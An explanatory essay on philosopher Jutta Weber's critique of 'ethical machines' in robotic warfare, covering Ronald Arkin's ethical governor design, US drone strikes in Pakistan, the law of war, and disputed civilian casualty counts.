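# Jutta Weber's critique of "ethical machines" in robotic warfare

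## Weber's 2009 chapter and the wars it was written about

In 2009, the philosopher of technology Jutta Weber objected to the idea that software can make a killing machine ethical. Weber's targets included the ethical governor, a component that the American roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed for armed robots. It would check each intended lethal action against coded rules and block any that broke one. Weber's central argument, the legitimation argument, is that presenting a weapon as ethical or precise makes its development and use easier to accept.

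Weber's *Robotic Warfare, Human Rights & the Rhetorics of Ethical Machines* (2009) is a 21-page chapter in a collection on robot ethics. When it came out, the United States was killing suspected militants in Pakistan with remotely piloted armed drones. The US military was also funding research on robots that might one day fire without human approval. *Mors Ex Machina*, a critical article from organisation studies, describes Arkin's work as a programme of the US Army Research Office.

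### Weber's path to military robots

Weber works in science and technology studies, the study of how research and engineering come about and whom they serve. Much of Weber's early work belongs to the field's feminist branch, which also covers how assumptions about gender get into a machine's design and into the way people talk about it. Weber's dissertation, published in 2003, was about concepts of nature in an age when science and engineering have grown together.

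Robots soon became a main subject of Weber's work. Her publication list at Paderborn University includes a 2005 article, "Helpless Machines and True Loving Caregivers", subtitled as a feminist critique of recent trends in human-robot interaction. In the same year, Weber and Corinna Bath wrote about "social" robots and "emotional" software agents, with both adjectives in quotation marks. A 2007 chapter compared human-robot interaction with its representation in the media. The phrase "ethical machines" also applies a human term to a device, so the adjective warrants the same caution, especially when the device is a weapon.

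Weber also worked in robot ethics through ETHICBOTS, a research project that the European Union funded from 2005 to 2008. It was the first European project on the ethics of robotics, according to TU Wien's page on Guglielmo Tamburrini, the Naples philosopher of science who coordinated it. The project covered how people interact with software agents, with robots that share their surroundings, and with devices implanted in the body. Its entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, lists responsibility for warfare applications, including "possibly unintended" ones, among the project's concerns, and gives its aim as shifting attention from limiting research to encouraging and guiding responsible work. Weber, Capurro and colleagues (2008) wrote one of the project's reports, *Techno-Ethical Case-Studies in Robotics, Bionics, and Related AI Agent Technologies*, with Weber as first of ten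 authors. A second report that year made recommendations for EU policy.

Weber has since held visiting professorships at Uppsala, Vienna and Twente, and is now professor of media, culture and society at Paderborn University in Germany. According to her short Re-Imagine Europe biography, *Jutta Weber*, she leads a German research network on meaningful human control, the proposed requirement that people keep real, informed authority over a weapon's use of force.

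### The book and the chapters beside Weber's

Capurro and Nagenborg's *Ethics and Robotics* (2009) grew out of the same circle. Capurro (2009) notes in the introduction that its ideas came up at several ETHICBOTS meetings. Akademische Verlagsgesellschaft in Heidelberg and IOS Press in Amsterdam published the book jointly, which is why some records name only one of them. Paderborn's repository lists Tamburrini, a contributor, as a third editor, but the printed book and the library catalogues list only Rafael Capurro and Michael Nagenborg.

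The book has nine chapters after the introduction. Peter Asaro asks what people should want from a robot ethic, Tamburrini looks at robot ethics from the philosophy of science, Barbara Becker writes about social robots as "emotional agents", Edoardo Datteri and Tamburrini discuss health care, Toyoaki Nishida writes on "robots with good will", and Capurro closes the book with its title chapter. The other three, on war, are consecutive and fill 55 of the 123 pages. The publisher's description, which the bookseller AbeBooks reproduces, puts the ethical questions people already face with robots ahead of the prospect of "moral machines", calling those questions less ambitious in theory and more important in practice. Weber was therefore not alone in the volume in doubting that moral machines were the right place to start.

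In *Robots in War*, the first of the war chapters, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) present much of the case that Weber opposed. They argue that robots feel no anger, fear or fatigue and so might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers do. Following Arkin, they ask not for a perfectly ethical robot but for one that behaves better than people on the battlefield, above all by breaking the law less often. They call this "a low standard to satisfy", though an important one. They also suggest that a robot could watch soldiers constantly and deter crimes by reporting them.

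The evidence cited about soldiers comes from a survey of US troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's Office. About 10% of the soldiers and marines said they had mistreated a non-combatant unnecessarily, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour. These figures show that human conduct could improve, but not that an "ethical machine" would do better, because none existed to compare with the soldiers.

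Lin and colleagues also acknowledge the risks. They ask whether the manufacturer, the commander or the machine would be responsible for an unlawful death. They worry about hacking and malfunction, and that countries might go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers were likely to die. They point out that the Pentagon's 2007 to 2032 roadmap for unmanned systems never uses the word "ethics". They add that no single programmer can predict what every command will do in a program with millions of lines, and that a robot that learns is even harder to predict.

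The chapter's proposals for handling these risks bear directly on Weber's complaint. The US Office of Naval Research sponsored the paper, whose stated aim is to guide research on autonomous military robots, not to limit it. It cites genetically modified food as a warning, since ignoring the risks there led to a public backlash that stalled progress. The stated hope is that early engagement with policymakers and the public will "head off a potential backlash". A chapter in the same book as Weber's thus openly states that attention to ethics can help a weapon technology advance. This only partly supports the legitimation argument, because it shows an intention but not whether talk of ethics wins acceptance. The same early attention could also expose a fault serious enough to stop a project.

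Jürgen Altmann's chapter, on preventive arms control for uninhabited military vehicles, stands between theirs and Weber's. Under preventive arms control, states agree by treaty to limit a weapon before armies come to depend on it. Arkin would instead build the restraint into each machine's software. Altmann and Weber appear together again in Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *High-Tech-Kriege*, a German collection on high-tech war that reprinted an essay by Weber on drones and the rhetoric of precision.

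### Predator, Reaper and the network behind them

The Predator, the aircraft that brought the subject into the news, began as a spy plane in the mid-1990s, and the United States armed it a few years later. On 4 February 2002 the CIA first used one for a targeted killing, which is a state's planned killing of a selected person it does not hold in custody. By 2009 the Predator and its successor, the Reaper, were carrying Hellfire missiles in combat. In *Predators or Plowshares?*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2009) listed Predator operations in Iraq, Afghanistan, Pakistan and northern Africa, and saw them as a glimpse of the future of high-tech war.

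Drones were attractive partly because they could stay in the air for so long. Homan (2011), in a speech on military robots, said the Predator could fly for 24 hours, long enough to watch a house or follow a car for a whole day. Drones also kept their crews safe, since they could sit thousands of miles from the people they killed. Sparrow thought this distance greatly lowered the psychological barriers to killing. There is also evidence against this view. Drone crews see their targets on screen, sometimes see civilians die by their own actions, and then drive home to their families at the end of a shift, and some of them suffer as a result.

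In a defence law of 2000, the US Congress also set the goal that a third of deep-strike aircraft should be unmanned by 2010 and a third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Lin and colleagues, who cite the law, feared that such deadlines would encourage a rush to field poorly designed machines. Most ground robots were still used for simpler tasks. News organisations reported that the United States had sent more than 5,000 of them to Iraq and Afghanistan, and that by 2007 they had neutralised 10,000 roadside bombs and similar devices.

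Drones were also part of a larger change in how Western forces planned to fight. Military planners called it network-centric warfare, in which aircraft, ground troops, analysts and commanders share data over common links so that one unit can act on what another has seen. A drone's camera may pick up a truck, an analyst on another continent may connect the truck with a name, and a commander somewhere else may order the strike. Weber writes in the abstract of *Armchair Warfare 'on Terrorism'* (2010), a companion to the 2009 chapter, that armed forces now compete for dominance through such networks more than through any single superior weapon. If so, studying only what the aircraft does will miss a good deal, since the decision to kill a particular person may take shape long before a missile is fired.

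Supporters of drones also made a moral case for them, based on precision. *Towards a genealogy of precision*, a study of the language of drone warfare, records the claim that drones help a commander tell fighters from civilians and so obey the law. In her 2010 abstract, Weber contrasts such confidence with reports from non-governmental organisations that more civilians were dying.

### Remote control and autonomy

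People fly all the aircraft described so far. In a Predator strike, a crew watches the video, people decide that the figure on the screen is the right target, someone with the authority approves the attack, and a crew member fires the missile. The crew may be mistaken or act on bad intelligence, but at each step a person makes the decision and could refuse.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People still decide where and when to activate it and what kinds of target it should look for. Its sensors and software then compare what they detect with a target description, and the weapon fires on a match. The US Department of Defense's 2012 definition includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as the weapons can select and engage targets without further human input. When an operator is supervising such a weapon,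 the safeguard depends on whether they can notice an error and intervene before it fires.

Usage at the time did not clearly distinguish remotely piloted weapons from autonomous ones. Homan called the Predator a killer robot in a speech, although it had a human pilot. Sparrow made the distinction in the later *Robots and Respect*, writing that remotely piloted drones had drawn attention to research on weapons able to select and attack targets without direct oversight. In 2009, Lin and colleagues judged that most, if not all, military robots in use or under development were "semi-autonomous at best".

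Partly automated weapons had already failed before Weber's chapter appeared. In October 2007, a semi-autonomous South African army cannon malfunctioned, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14. According to early reports from Iraq in spring 2008, armed ground robots called SWORDS had turned their guns on friendly troops without a command. According to later reports, this had not happened, and the robots had malfunctioned only during development and testing.

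The debate about ethical machines depends on the difference between remote-controlled and autonomous weapons. Deaths from drone strikes are evidence about decisions that people made with remote-controlled weapons, and they cannot show directly what an autonomous weapon would do. A critic who cites these deaths against autonomous weapons therefore needs a further argument, for instance that the same institutions would use both weapons for the same purposes and defend them in the same words. A defender who cites the precision of missiles in favour of autonomy also needs a further argument, because precision is the ability to hit the point at which someone aims, and a machine that must choose that point needs judgement as well.

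### The rules a robot would have to follow

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, limits whom and what a force may attack and by what means. Two of its duties come up constantly in arguments about armed robots.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. A drone crew may fire at a man launching mortar rounds from a field, but not at a farmer working in the next field, even if the farmer also carries a rifle because everyone in the district does.

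Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. Sharkey (2009), writing against autonomous weapons, quotes the principle that the expected loss of life and damage to property must not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying a large ammunition store may be lawful even if a night watchman will probably die, but flattening a full apartment block to kill one foot soldier is not. The law sets no numerical threshold for cases in between, and a commander has to weigh the expected harm against the military advantage without a common unit of measurement. Sharkey feared that autonomous weapons could violate both principles, and pointed out that a machine cannot be held accountable for a violation before a tribunal.

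Rules of engagement are orders that tell a force when, where and against whom it may use weapons, and they are often stricter than the law. For example, a commander may forbid any strike within 500 metres of a mosque without a general's approval, even if the law would permit some of them. These orders can change from week to week. Lin and colleagues treat a breach of either the law of war or the rules of engagement as unlawful behaviour. They suggest that programming a robot to comply with both would be enough for now, but grant that this may be harder than it looks.

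All of these rules concern conduct within a war. Just war theory, the philosophical tradition behind much of the law, treats the decision to go to war as a separate question. A robot could therefore obey every rule of conduct in a war that its government had no right to start. The worry that robots make war easier to enter concerns the decision to go to war, so no check on individual shots can address it.

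Human rights law starts from the individual's right to life. Outside armed conflict, it permits agents of the state to kill only when nothing less will stop an imminent threat to life, so police who can arrest a suspect must do so. The law of war, by contrast, allows an army to kill an enemy soldier who is asleep, retreating or no danger at that moment, because the soldier belongs to the other side.

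Suppose an intelligence agency believes that a man asleep in a house in a Pakistani village is planning bombings. If he is a fighter in an armed conflict that extends to the village, killing him with a missile may be lawful, subject to distinction and proportionality. If no such conflict exists there, he is a criminal suspect, and the same strike unlawfully deprives him of his life. *Article 51 Self-Defence Against Individuals*, a legal study of targeted killing, finds the law unsettled even within a war, because the law of war and human rights law both apply, yet killings that satisfy the law of war will systematically violate the right to life. The study connects this difficulty to a change in war, which people once understood as a contest between anonymous collectives and which now singles out individuals.

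The United States regarded its campaign against al-Qaeda as an armed conflict that extended beyond Afghanistan, and so judged its killings elsewhere by the more permissive rules of the law of war. Critics answered that an armed conflict does not extend to every place a suspect goes. In her 2010 abstract, Weber asks whether targeted assassinations, robots and network-centric warfare are together weakening international humanitarian law, and the title of her 2009 chapter names both human rights and robotic warfare. Testing a strike for distinction and proportionality, as software like the ethical governor is meant to do, presupposes that the law of war governs the strike, which was in dispute for strikes on villages in Pakistan.

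## How Arkin's ethical governor was designed to work

Ronald Arkin designed the governor at the Georgia Institute of Technology in a three-year project funded by the US Army Research Office. The project's final report, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), describes two tasks. The first was to survey what the military, roboticists, policymakers and the public thought of lethal robots. The second was to give a robot an artificial "conscience", meaning limits on its actions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

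### Why a robot might behave better than a soldier

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin gives several reasons why robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do and so kill fewer civilians.

A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot, because waiting could be fatal. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait, and its commander can accept losing it. Designers can also leave out the fear and anger that push soldiers towards crimes. Arkin argues that robots could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. This may have contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people and to combine information from more sources faster.

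Arkin's points about fear and self-preservation are the strongest, since they follow from what a machine is. His points about sensors and information are forecasts, which he makes "despite the current state of the art". Arkin also lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, from revenge and looting to error, and calls such thinking alien to artificial intelligence. This is fair for revenge but not for error, since software also makes errors.

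The case against soldiers relies on the Army survey that Lin and colleagues also cited. A mental health team collected anonymous answers from 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq in 2006. Besides the 10% figure for mistreatment, the survey found that 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. Asked whether they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant, 60% of marines and 45% of soldiers did not say yes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, 41% of soldiers and 44% of marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life. Gale Pollock, the Army's acting surgeon general, asked the public to remember that these troops had been seeing their friends injured.

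The survey supports Arkin best on anger, since angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants. But "mistreatment" in the survey meant needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone, while the governor checks only lethal attacks. The findings Arkin lists also don't include how often troops mistook a civilian for a fighter, which is needed to compare troops with robots.

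### From a proposed attack to a decision

Arkin named the ethical governor after James Watt's governor, a device that kept a steam engine running within safe limits. It is separate software between the robot's controller, which proposes an action, and the hardware that carries it out. It is meant to check the proposed action before the robot fires.

Let ρ be the action the controller proposes, and P_l-unethical the set of all unethical lethal actions. The design requires that ρ ∉ P_l-unethical for every action the robot performs. When a proposed attack falls inside that set, the governor replaces it with the "null response", meaning no attack. The formula does not specify how to identify the attacks in the set, which the governor does through a series of checks.

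The robot's perception software first gives each possible target a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a certainty, λ. Before the mission, people set a threshold, τ, for each class. If λ is below τ, the robot may not attack, though it can manoeuvre for a better look. The design also lets intelligence from the US military's information network revise the estimate. The governor then turns this information into simple logical statements, such as "target within kill zone" or "target near a medical facility", and re-evaluates them whenever the controller proposes an action.

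The constraints are coded rules of two types. Prohibitions forbid an attack and come from the laws of war or the rules of engagement. Obligations require an attack and come only from the rules of engagement. Each has a logical form that the software can test and a plain description for human readers. For example, the logical form of the prohibition on attacking cultural property is true when the robot has identified a target and the target is near a cultural landmark.

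The governor tests the prohibitions first and blocks the attack if any applies. If none applies, it checks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the robot does not fire, even at a lawful target. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the software reclassifies it as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.

An attack that passes these tests goes to the collateral damage estimator, which also chooses the weapon. The estimator starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and tries different release positions. It discards any position that would break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest, and keeps the least harmful. It then compares that harm with a limit that depends on the target's military importance. The prototype used the following limits.

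| Military necessity of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

If the harm is too great, the estimator moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack.

The whole procedure amounts to this rule:

Permit(ρ) ⇔ A ∧ (λ ≥ τ) ∧ (∀c ∈ C_forbidden: ¬c) ∧ (∃c ∈ C_obligate: c) ∧ W

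In words, the robot may fire if and only if five conditions hold:

- A: the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has accepted responsibility.
- λ ≥ τ: the software is certain enough of what the target is.
- ∀c ∈ C_forbidden: ¬c: no active prohibition is true.
- ∃c ∈ C_obligate: c: at least one active obligation is true.
- W: the estimator has found a weapon and release position with acceptable harm.

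Arkin's team invented the damage limits for the demonstration, so the numbers matter little. But any working version of the governor would need a table of such limits, and someone would have to decide beforehand how important each kind of target is and how many deaths count as "medium". The law leaves that judgement to a commander weighing a particular attack.

### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin's team tested the rules on a simulated drone that patrols a fixed route. It may attack enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two kill zones. For the demonstration, the team set the controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified.

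In the first zone, the drone detects a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the controller proposes to fire. The evidence includes four statements: the drone has identified the target, the target is a group of soldiers, it is inside the kill zone, and it is near a cultural landmark. The first and last statements trigger the prohibition on attacking cultural property, so the third condition of the rule fails. The governor blocks the attack without checking obligations or weapons. It reports the reason to the robot's planning software, and the drone resumes its mission.

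Most people would agree with this result, but it depends on the site being marked on the map. The prohibition that stopped the attack covers landmarks, not funerals. If the same soldiers were burying a comrade in an unmarked field, it would not apply. Given an order to engage groups of soldiers, the governor would go on to select a weapon.

In the second zone, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a stationary taxi to its south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the drone has an obligation to engage enemy convoys. It carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs. In the team's invented figures, a Hellfire has a 20% chance of destroying a small convoy and can harm civilians within 20 feet, while a GBU-12 has a 90% chance and can harm civilians within 2,000 feet. The estimator rejects release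 positions that would damage the hospital or the apartments, and selects a position for a GBU-12 that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi.

Arkin's team presented this as a case of minimised harm. But the published procedure stops at the first weapon with an acceptable position, so it finds the least harmful way to drop the bomb without checking whether a missile would have spared the taxi.

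### Guilt, responsibility and the override

The governor was one of four recommendations in Arkin's 2007 design. Another was to build ethical limits into the controller itself, so that it would propose fewer unlawful attacks. The other two were the ethical adaptor and the responsibility advisor.

The ethical adaptor models guilt as a number that rises when an attack does more harm than the software predicted. As the number grows, the robot loses the use of its weapons. This could stop a faulty robot from repeating a mistake, but only after the first victims, and only if the robot detects the harm. If it recorded a dead civilian as a fighter, for example, that death would not raise the number.

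Before the mission, the operator learns from the responsibility advisor what responsibility comes with deploying the robot, and the governor blocks lethal action until someone has accepted it. This partly answers critics who fear that nobody would be accountable for a robot's killings, because there is a record of who accepted responsibility. But the record cannot show that this person could have foreseen what the software would do.

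Operators can also override the governor. Each constraint is marked active or inactive, and the governor ignores inactive ones. This lets a commander fit the rules to a mission, but switching off a prohibition also removes an obstacle to firing. Changes to the stored laws of war therefore need "two-key" permission, so one person cannot make them alone.

Arkin also suggested that an operator could watch the robot's reasoning and step in before an unethical attack. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, objects that waiting for a human gives up much of the military benefit of autonomy, namely speed and the ability to operate without a radio link. Some designers would have the robot call for help in difficult cases. Sparrow replies that recognising a difficult case takes the same judgement as resolving it, so a machine that lacks this judgement cannot identify the cases in which it should call.

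### What the project built

Arkin's system ran only in simulation. Arkin reports prototypes of the governor, the responsibility advisor and the guilt model in MissionLab, the laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. The project did not put the governor on an armed aircraft, and no armed force is known to have fielded it. Both demonstration scenarios begin with a correctly identified enemy, so they show that software can apply the rules consistently once it has the right facts, but not how often a robot would get the facts right.

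Arkin acknowledged that the work was at an early stage, calling its steps "very preliminary" in the 2007 report. The security writer Schneier (2008) reproduced the passage in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. Arkin repeated the phrase in 2010 and listed finding better ways to tell combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that remained.

### A civilian with the wrong label

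The most direct technical objection concerns those missing facts. The perception software might classify a farmer with a rifle as a "combatant" with a certainty of 0.95, when the threshold is 0.90. If the farmer is inside the kill zone, far from any hospital or landmark, and the drone has orders to engage armed fighters, every check passes and the governor permits the attack. The damage estimate is also wrong, because it counts the farmer as the target and not as a civilian casualty. The threshold helps only if the certainty is reliable, and software can assign a high certainty to a wrong classification.

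Arkin's team called accurate identification a major assumption of the research. Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, thought the assumption unjustified. An instruction such as "if civilian, do not shoot" works only if the computer has a definition of a civilian, and the law does not supply one that a machine could use. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and requires forces to treat anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian. Cameras and heat sensors may show that something is a human being, but in Sharkey's view little more. People make the distinction by working out what others intend. Sharkey's examples are children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. The second is close to Arkin's cemetery scenario, in which the system relied on a map instead of an understanding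 of intent.

Sharkey's article also describes a case that helps Arkin, because human control did not prevent a mistake. In 2002, CIA operators using a Predator mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden and fired a missile that killed three people. Later reports identified them as local men collecting scrap metal. Sharkey answers that people who make such mistakes can be held to account, but that is a separate issue from whether machines would make more of them.

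People close to the military had doubts too. John Canning, writing from experience with US Navy weapons, and Dabringer (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, noted that insurgents and civilians dress alike, so even human troops struggle to tell them apart. They put the chance of delivering a bug-free ethics module on the first attempt near zero. After talking to Pentagon lawyers, Canning also thought a machine that chose human targets by itself was unlikely to pass legal review. He preferred autonomous weapons that attack "the bow" or "the arrow" but not "the archer", such as systems that shoot down missiles.

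Sparrow makes a similar distinction. The governor does nothing to identify targets, though better computer vision might make that problem manageable. Judging context is harder, because in some places men carry rifles as a matter of honour, and an unconscious soldier can look like one lying in ambush. Sparrow therefore thinks autonomous weapons are unlikely to be ethical against insurgents or infantry in towns for the foreseeable future. Submarines, aircraft and tanks are easier to recognise and often have fewer civilians near them, and machines might even outperform people against them. The feasibility objection therefore applies only to certain kinds of war, including the wars against insurgents that Sharkey had in mind.

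Arkin answers that such robots should not be used until they match human performance. This accepts the objection for now and leaves testing to determine when robots meet that standard. Sparrow disputes the standard itself. A soldier who carelessly kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse himself by saying that others kill three, so a lower death toll justifies using the robot only if the toll is all that matters. In Arkin's own opinion survey, 66% of respondents also wanted robots held to higher ethical standards than soldiers. They were mostly young, educated Western men who liked technology, so the figure is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. Still, if a robot really did kill fewer civilians, more civilians would die if armies waited for a perfect one, and Sparrow's argument does not change that.

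By 2026, machine vision had improved greatly since Arkin's prototype. Software could pick out people and vehicles in drone video, and some drones in the war in Ukraine could stay on a target after an operator had selected it. Recognising a person or a rifle solves only part of Sharkey's problem, because it doesn't establish whether the person is a lawful target. Testing is also unfinished. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes recent work for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on scoring how ready a weapon is to comply with the law. A score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means minimal compliance. They plan to run many simulated variations of a mission and record, among other things, how well the weapon senses its targets. Their example is the 2009 convoy between the hospital, the apartments and the taxi, and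 it still begins after the drone has correctly identified the enemy.

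## Weber's argument that ethical software makes killing by machine acceptable

Weber's main objection concerns how governments and the public come to accept a weapon, so even a governor that never mistook a farmer for a fighter would not answer it. In the title of her 2009 chapter, Weber treats "ethical machines" as rhetoric. Her 2011 essay *Vorratsbomben im Himmel* ("Bombs in store in the sky"), written for a German book on military robots, explains how such rhetoric could lead to deaths. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung reprinted a shortened version in 2013.

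Weber describes two ways of talking about drone strikes, one openly contemptuous and one that sounds humane. US officials call a successful killing a "bug splat". They use the same name for the computer simulation of a missile's impact that crews request before firing, and it is also the name of a children's game about squashing beetles. The military and its supporters also praise drones as precise and intelligent weapons that spare the innocent. Weber thinks this humane language is dangerous too, because it provides the justification for using explosives where civilians live.

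Her argument, with the extension to ethical software, runs as follows:

1. Armed forces and their supporters describe a new weapon as precise and humane.
2. That description gives them a justification for using explosives in civilian areas.
3. Explosives in civilian areas injure and kill civilians.
4. The description therefore leads to more civilian deaths, and also makes the violence look acceptable.
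5. Calling an autonomous weapon "ethical" has the same effect as calling a drone "precise".
6. Ethical software therefore makes killing by machine easier to accept, and may lead to more of it.

Steps 1 to 4 come from the 2011 essay and concern drones with human pilots. Step 5 is an analogy, and the legitimation argument against the ethical governor depends on it.

The analogy has some support. *Anonymes Töten durch neue Technologien?*, the introduction to a 2014 issue of a German journal on military ethics, presents autonomous weapons in the terms that Weber had criticised for drones. It raises ethical doubts only after stating that human failure is no longer a source of error and that precise warfare with combat robots reduces collateral damage. No robot of the kind Arkin proposed had ever seen combat, so these claims were hopes stated as facts. But the two cases differ. Calling a missile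 "precise" changes nothing about it, whereas a governor is a working part that would block some attacks, so the label "ethical" would be partly true if the governor worked.

### What a drone's cameras make possible

Weber accepts that the technology could, in theory, help protect civilians. According to the essay, a Predator's camera can show a car's number plate from 7,000 metres, so crews who watch a target for hours could distinguish fighters from civilians precisely and hold their fire whenever civilians were near. Here Weber cites her July 2010 interview with *Die Zeit*. She also notes that the video is often mediocre or poor and is demanding to watch. Even so, she finds it surprising that drones kill so many civilians.

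The political scientist Herfried Münkler, writing in the same Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung collection, also considers drone cameras but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that a controller far from danger can send the drone around again to check that an apparent group of fighters is not a wedding party. He thinks civilian harm has probably fallen as drones have replaced fighter-bombers carrying unguided bombs, and says that when a strike goes wrong, people have usually misidentified the target. He regards much of the criticism of drones as nostalgia for chivalrous combat. That may be true of complaints that drone crews are cowards, but it does not answer Weber's objection about civilian deaths.

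Weber and Münkler agree that crews have the means to look carefully, but disagree about whether crews and the agencies that direct them do so. Weber's example is the first drone strike under President Obama, on 23 January 2009, which hit the home of Malik Gulistan Khan, a tribal elder on a pro-government peace committee. It killed him, three of his sons and another relative. A sharper camera would not have prevented this if the crew was already targeting the wrong house.

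The long flights themselves also do harm. A fighter-bomber stays over an area for an hour or two, but drones can keep missiles overhead day and night, hence the essay's title. Muhammad Shafique, a psychiatrist in Peshawar, told a Canadian reporter whom Weber quotes that more and more people were suffering from insomnia, headaches and anxiety. An ethical governor would not help them, because it checks proposed attacks and their fear comes from the hours between attacks.

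### Who answers for the dead, and under which law

Critics of autonomous weapons often worry that nobody would answer for the deaths they cause. Weber's drone texts show that people can escape responsibility even when they make every decision themselves. In *Armchair Warfare 'on Terrorism'*, she quotes the journalist Jane Mayer, who found "no visible system of accountability" for the CIA's strikes in Pakistan, a country with which the United States was not at war. In the 2011 essay, she adds that the military and the CIA could review the video of each strike to judge whether the attack was lawful, but that they evidently did not, or at least not in public.

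In July 2011, three Pakistani tribal elders filed a complaint against John Rizzo, the CIA's former chief lawyer, who had advised on the drone programme. Kareem Khan had lost a son and a brother, and Maezol Khan a seven-year-old son. Sadaullah had lost three relatives, both legs and an eye. The responsibility advisor in Arkin's software keeps a record, but it would not have helped these men if the CIA had kept it secret, so this part of Weber's case is more about secrecy than about the software.

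In the legal part of her case, Weber asks how the United States categorized people in northern Pakistan as fighters or civilians. She cites as a precedent the "free fire zone" of the Vietnam War, in which US forces treated everyone present as a lawful target, including children and elderly villagers. She also draws on Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, who study classification and argue that every category gives weight to some points of view and silences others.

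This is a serious problem for the governor, because it enforces whatever categories people give it. Suppose a state defines every man of military age in a district as a combatant. Perception software could then label such men with complete accuracy, and the governor could permit attacks on them that break no coded rule but could still be unlawful.

Some critics found that governments were already stretching the law in this way. In *Killer Drones, Legal Ethics, and the Inconvenient Referent*, Ramazani examines speeches and legal documents of the Obama administration and finds its use of "enemy combatant" legally problematic. An essay from the European Society of International Law warns that accepting Western governments' justifications for strikes outside a confined armed conflict would distort the law. The result might be a "zombie", either a new administrative law for executions abroad or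 a space with no law at all. Weber says in the 2011 essay that her group in the ETHICBOTS project had been drawing attention since 2008 to the problems drones raise under international law, and she cites the group's case studies and her chapters of 2009 and 2010.

### How many civilians the strikes killed

Weber claims that talk of precision raises civilian deaths, and *Armchair Warfare 'on Terrorism'* gives two sets of figures on the toll in Pakistan. Peter Bergen and Katherine Tiedemann of the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that about a third of the dead were civilians. *The News*, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that only 10 of 60 strikes had hit their intended targets, killing 14 wanted al-Qaeda leaders and 687 civilians.

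The table adds two later totals for the whole campaign, which ended in 2018. One is from the same think tank, by then called New America, and the other from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London.

| Count | Period | Strikes | People killed | Civilians among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen and Tiedemann | January 2006 to mid-October 2009 | 82 | 750–1,000 | 250–320 |
| *The News* | January 2006 to April 2009 | 60 | 701 | 687 |
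| New America | 2004 to 2018 | 414 | 2,366–3,702 | 245–303 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 2004 to 2018 | 430 | 2,515–4,026 | 424–969 |

The two early counts roughly agree on how many people died but disagree about who they were. *The News* reports about 12 deaths per strike, and Bergen and Tiedemann report between 9 and 12. The newspaper divided the dead into only wanted leaders and innocent civilians, so it must have counted any ordinary fighters as civilians. Bergen and Tiedemann counted many of the dead as militants. Weber says nobody could settle the matter because there were no official numbers and journalists could hardly enter the tribal areas.

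The civilian death count is still uncertain, even after revision. New America's civilian total for the whole campaign is slightly lower than Bergen and Tiedemann's estimate for less than four years of it, so the think tank must have reclassified some of the early deaths. It later used a separate column for people whose status it could not determine. The Bureau's upper figure is more than three times New America's.

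The counts show that strikes advertised as precise killed hundreds of civilians. They do not show Weber's stronger claim, that drones kill more civilians than conventional bombing does, because none of them includes conventional bombing. Her 2011 essay gives no figures for it either. Statman (2014), who thinks drones may be ethical progress, asks in *Drones, Robots and the Ethics of War* for sound evidence that they endanger civilians more than other weapons do.

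The right comparison depends on what the United States would have done without drones. If it would have sent bombers, Münkler's comparison applies and drones may have saved lives. If it would have left the villages alone, every civilian killed by a drone is an additional death. Weber's argument assumes something close to the second case. That assumption is plausible for Pakistan, where open bombing by a country not at war with it would have been much harder to defend, but the casualty figures cannot show whether it is correct.

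People piloted all these aircraft, so the figures are relevant to ethical software only through the analogy in step 5. But Arkin also faces a practical difficulty. Testing a robot's labels against real strikes requires knowing which of the dead were civilians, and investigators who had weeks to ask questions could not agree on that.

### What the word "ethical" adds

Noel Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman share Weber's suspicion of the vocabulary and apply the phrase "wishful mnemonics" to autonomous weapons. The computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the phrase in 1976 for the habit of naming software after the human ability its programmer hopes it will have. A programmer who calls a routine "UNDERSTAND" may persuade himself and others that it understands something. McDermott suggested renaming the routine "G0034" to see whether anyone still believed that.

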